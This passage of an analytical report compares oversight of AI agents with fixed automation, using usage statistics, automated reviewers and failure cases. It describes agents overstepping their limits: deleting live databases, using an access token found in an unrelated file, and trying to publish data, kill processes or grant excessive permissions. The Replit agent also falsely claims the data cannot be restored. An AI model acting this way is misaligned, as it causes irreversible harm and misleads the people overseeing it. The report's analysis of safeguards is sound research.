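Most clusters of calls were low-risk, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money. Averages can also hide dangerous calls, since one trade among many harmless ones might empty an account.

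About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because, when it checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

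### Why these records can't compare pipelines with agents

Anthropic counted any AI system with tools as an agent, including a pipeline where a model calls a tool inside a fixed step, rather than infer how its customers had built their systems. An analyst might recognise a pipeline because its calls always come in the same order, but would first have to link the calls into sessions.

The autonomy score doesn't reliably distinguish fixed pipelines from model-directed agents. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, close to cryptocurrency trading, even though a program that sends reminders may follow the same steps every morning.

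The records also leave out much of what pipelines do. In the refund pipeline, code sends the $60 for the kettle, so Anthropic would see no payment call. In the agent version, the same payment is a tool call and could count among the irreversible 0.8%.

Mistakes about human involvement could make pipelines look better supervised than they are. In Anthropic's example, a model moderates a user's message, so the input contains a person's words even though nobody is directing the model. The first step of the refund pipeline is similar, so Claude might record human involvement just because a customer wrote in.

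### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts, so the share of prompts refused more than halved between the two posts. Agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have become less careful.

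An approval rate doesn't show how carefully users review prompts. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses the five dangerous ones, along with 25 that are harmless but unwanted. Another refuses 30 at random and usually lets all five dangerous ones through, yet both users approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that many real users are closer to the second user.

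The 97% also excludes actions that never produce an approval prompt. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these users had allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Rejection rates differ between plans and prompts partly because a task may have one plan but dozens of prompts. If a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt, she will refuse at least one of 16 prompts about 39% of the time, the same as the rejection rate for a single plan.

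People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributes to users about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it, such as which files to change). Users may push back on plans because they see planning decisions as their own. Their rejections show that they engage with plans, but they might still miss a dangerous step.

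### Harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared outcomes in its August figures. These cover May and June 2026 sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

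Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a similar gap at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions trigger flags, the rate is 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

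Users also chose their own mode. Those who turned on auto mode may have been more skilled or working on less sensitive projects, which would make the mode look safer than it is. They may instead have used it for long, ambitious runs with more opportunities for damage, in which case the comparison would understate its benefit.

Some of the gap may also come from users' broad rules for Python and similar languages, which auto mode suspends, rather than from people approving harmful actions one by one.

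A better comparison became possible in August, when auto mode became the default for individual and team plans but not yet for enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed in each group, using a random sample of all sessions instead of flagged ones. Users' own preferences would affect the result less because the default changed for many people at once. The comparison would still be between reviewers, so it wouldn't show how fixed pipelines differ from model-directed agents.

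### Records from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have published similar figures for their own automated reviewers. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. A second agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

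*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. About 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at least once.

| Company | Who reviews | Which actions reach the reviewer | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The user | Those that still trigger a permission prompt | 3% |
| OpenAI | A second agent | Those that would leave the sandbox | About 1% |
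| Cursor | An automated classifier | Those that its allowlists and sandbox don't already cover | About 4% |

The refusal rates can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each reviewer sees a different selection of actions. If a company lets more routine actions through before the review stage, its reviewer will see a riskier mix, and a good reviewer should then refuse a larger share.

A refusal rate is more informative alongside the share of overreach that the reviewer catches. Trębacz and colleagues report that the second agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex exceeded what the user wanted. This suggests that the agent refuses few requests in real work because most are safe, though real overreach may be harder to recognise than the artificial cases. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the agent.

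At OpenAI, a model chose every step, but 93% of the actions needed no individual review by a person or by software, largely because of the sandbox.

### Less need, less feasibility or more trust?

A few long unattended runs could account for much of the fall in human involvement from 87% to 67% on complex tasks, because Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than tasks. For example, if people supervise nine complex tasks of 100 calls each and a tenth runs unattended for 450 calls, they are involved in 90% of the tasks but only 67% of the calls.

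The first of Anthropic's two explanations for the fall is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Records from Codex support this for the heaviest users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of individual users who, in a given month, gave Codex at least one task that would take a person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. In one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once at some point. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, which is too much for one person to approve step by step. Most Codex users outside OpenAI are far from this limit, since about two thirds of them never ran two agents at once that week.

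Anthropic's second explanation is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who trust agents with more freedom. Other evidence suggests that the person matters a great deal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave agents varied more from one developer to another than from one kind of work to another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. These patterns are the opposite of what one would expect if people decided how much to check mainly by what the task needed.

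Some of the trust may be justified. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a prompt from someone who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, and a novice's prompt led to five. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge reached verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions. People who give precise instructions and notice mistakes may be able to delegate more without losing quality.

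The main argument that less oversight is needed is that models have improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But success rates don't measure harmful side effects. A trend over time also can't explain why complex tasks, which have more steps where something can go wrong, get less human involvement than simple ones in the same period.

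One of the few studies to compare oversight with an outcome, by Baumann and colleagues, also gives reason for caution. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all the committed code or only part of it. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the rates of pushback did not reflect the difference in security.

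On balance, feasibility and trust explain the fall better than reduced need does. A complex task could still need fewer approvals along the way if someone can test the finished work, which is often possible with software. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent-written pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for someone to accept them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it, and this check would not appear in a log of approval prompts.

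Projects accepted about 81% of the changes handled by one person and 80% of those handled by several, but the researchers didn't track how many later caused problems.

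## Failures in fixed and in model-directed systems

Usage records mostly describe work that went well. Investigations of serious failures can test the claim that a fixed system is safe with little supervision, since one clear counterexample disproves it. But a few cases can't show which design fails more often, because people investigate harmful failures and rarely count the runs that caused no harm. If ten pipeline failures and ten agent failures made the news in a year, but companies had run pipelines on 100 times as many tasks, the agents' rate of newsworthy failures per task would be 100 times higher.

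The two fixed systems in the table used no language model, so they are evidence about predetermined automation in general.

| Case | What chose the steps | What the system could affect | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Fixed rules | Welfare recipients' debts, benefits and tax refunds | The government refunded the money years later, but couldn't undo the distress |
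| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fixed code | Share orders on US markets | No |
| Replit, 2025 | A model | A live company database | Yes, the user restored the data |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A model | Everything in a cloud account | The host recovered the data after customers had lost access |
| Three actions at Anthropic, reported in 2026 | A model | Internal files, running programs and cloud permissions | An automated check blocked the actions first |

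### One wrong rule for every debt

Australia's Department of Human Services built Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The system compared the income she had reported with the tax office's records and asked her to go online to explain any discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or confirmed her employer's total, it spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

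If a woman had no work for half the year and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half, her $26,000 would average $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would count $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing.

According to the official inquiry's account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year before the scheme began, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Its designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible, which left recipients to find the errors themselves. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and could ask about earnings from five years earlier, even though it had told people on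 its website to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact.

A small test before launch could have exposed the faulty rule. Even if only one debt in five had been wrong, comparing 20 debts with payslips would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error. The department had already made such a comparison in 2014, and just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

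These findings didn't stop the launch, partly because the Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing that proposal. It also concluded that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and reported that the system's rules matched the law. More testing would have achieved little unless the results reached someone willing and able to stop the scheme.

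Later corrections didn't fix the rule either. Members of an appeals tribunal overturned individual debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department dealt with those cases but kept using averages until November 2019. When a fixed system gets one case wrong, every similar case may be wrong too, so the reviewer needs a way to get the rule changed.

Having a person approve each debt would have helped only if that person had independent evidence. A clerk who confirmed that the code had divided $26,000 by 26 correctly would still have approved the wrong debt. The government cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion, including $746 million that it refunded to about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider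 giving a body the power to audit such systems.

### Old code on one server

Robodebt's rule was wrong from the start, whereas Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a sound plan but made a mistake installing the software. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes software that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, a technician put new code on only seven of the firm's eight servers.

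That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The program originally stopped trading once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and didn't retest the program. On August 1, 2012, the server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

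Checking every path through the new code wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the eighth server was running different code. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

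People were watching the system when trading began. Senior staff saw large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitor didn't show the limit and couldn't stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Staff tried removing the new code from the seven working servers while the system kept trading, and this switched on the old program on those servers too.

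Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Nobody could have reacted that quickly or approved almost 1,500 trades a second. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders before anyone worked out what was wrong.

### A freeze that the software didn't enforce

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that changes to the project were frozen and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

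The agent was supposed to get Lemkin's approval before acting, which seemed to be the closest form of oversight, but the software evidently didn't block the deletion when he hadn't approved it. Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, which would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored the same instructions.

The agent also said that Lemkin couldn't restore the database. He later recovered the data himself, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on it. People who supervise an agent therefore need a way to find out, without relying on the agent, what they can undo.

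Much of this account comes from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent's later explanation that it had panicked is weaker evidence, because a model may not correctly explain its own behaviour.

### A token in an unrelated file

In April 2026, a coding agent did more damage to a working business when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found that some login details didn't match. According to Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, it then searched for an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token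 to delete the storage that held the database.

Crane said the token was for managing web addresses. But it gave access to everything in PocketOS's account with Railway, its cloud host, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access level obvious. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

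The way the agent requested the deletion also determined whether PocketOS could undo it. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing storage that a person deleted through its website, but erased it immediately when a program sent the request directly. An owner who knew only the website might reasonably have assumed that deletions were reversible and let an agent make them without review. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

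Railway recovered the database, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies had already lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect cars. Other owners may not recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that was lost and couldn't air.

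Crane said the request had no confirmation step. A simple approval prompt might not have been enough, because the request identified the storage only by a string of letters and numbers. A reviewer would have seen that the agent wanted to delete something, but not that a business depended on it. A useful prompt would have shown that the request would immediately delete the live database.

Crane and Railway each had an interest in who was blamed, but their accounts agree on the main events. A fixed script with the same token could also have deleted the database, but only if a programmer had written that step. A programmer would be unlikely to write a script that searched unrelated files for credentials and tried them. Both the agent's freedom to choose its steps and the token's broad access contributed to the failure.

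### Three actions stopped inside Anthropic

Anthropic describes three similar actions by Claude that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running together. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.
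- When a user asked for read-only access to billing information, it tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account.

The users had set the tasks, but software checked the actions before they ran. When the check stopped an action, Claude found a safer approach or consulted the user. These cases show that a fast automated check can stop an action that nobody anticipated, without a person watching every step. They don't show how often it does so, because Anthropic chose three successes to illustrate its product. In the company's own tests, the check missed some dangerous actions.

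The possible harms also differ in how easy they are to undo. An administrator can withdraw excessive access, although someone may already have used it. Restarting a training job may lose work done since it was last saved. Deleting a public report won't remove other people's copies. Anthropic now puts leaks of code or secrets in a category that the check is designed never to approve. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

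In both the failed upload and the mismatched login at PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle and tried a workaround outside the original request. An owner could require approval whenever an agent responds to an error by using new credentials, deleting data or sending information somewhere new. OpenAI's suggested trigger for escalation, repeated failure, could come too late because the first workaround may do the damage. Two cases are too few to show how well the approval rule would work.

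### Repeated errors and unforeseen actions

The fixed systems repeated an error across thousands or millions of transactions, while the agents took, or tried to take, actions that nobody had listed for the task. This difference affects where human effort is most useful.

A repeated error is relatively easy to find in a sample. Suppose the programmer sets the refund pipeline to count the 30-day limit from the order date instead of the delivery date. Every customer whose kettle arrives late gets too little time to return it. If this mistake causes a fifth of refusals, checking 20 refusals against delivery records will almost certainly reveal it. The shop can then correct the code and reopen the earlier cases.

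Sampling is much less effective against a rare action by an agent. If an agent deletes important data in one of every 10,000 runs, a review of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including a deletion. Even if the reviewer finds one, the data may already be gone. Restricting the agent's access and reviewing irreversible actions in advance offer better protection because they apply before the harm occurs. As in the expected-loss model, these measures can reduce the loss even when the error rate stays the same.

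An owner can't list every sequence of steps an agent might choose, but can often list what the agent's credentials allow. Before launch, the owner could put a harmless test token in an unrelated file and see whether the agent uses it. Even if the agent doesn't, it might still use a real one, so keeping powerful tokens out of its reach is still safer.

However, the two kinds of protection overlap. Knight's system was fixed, but it acted so quickly that sampling its trades the next day would have been useless. It needed validation before launch and an automatic limit while it ran. Agents can also repeat mistakes, because thousands of users may give the same model similar tasks. Developers may not expect an agent to delete a live database during a particular task, but after the Replit and PocketOS cases, they can plan for that type of failure.

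A limit has to cover every way the agent could take the action. The $100 cap inside the refund agent's payment function works if that function is the only way to pay. If the agent can also run code and finds the shop's key for its payment provider, it could send $5,000 without calling the function. The shop would need to keep that key away from the agent or have the provider enforce the cap.
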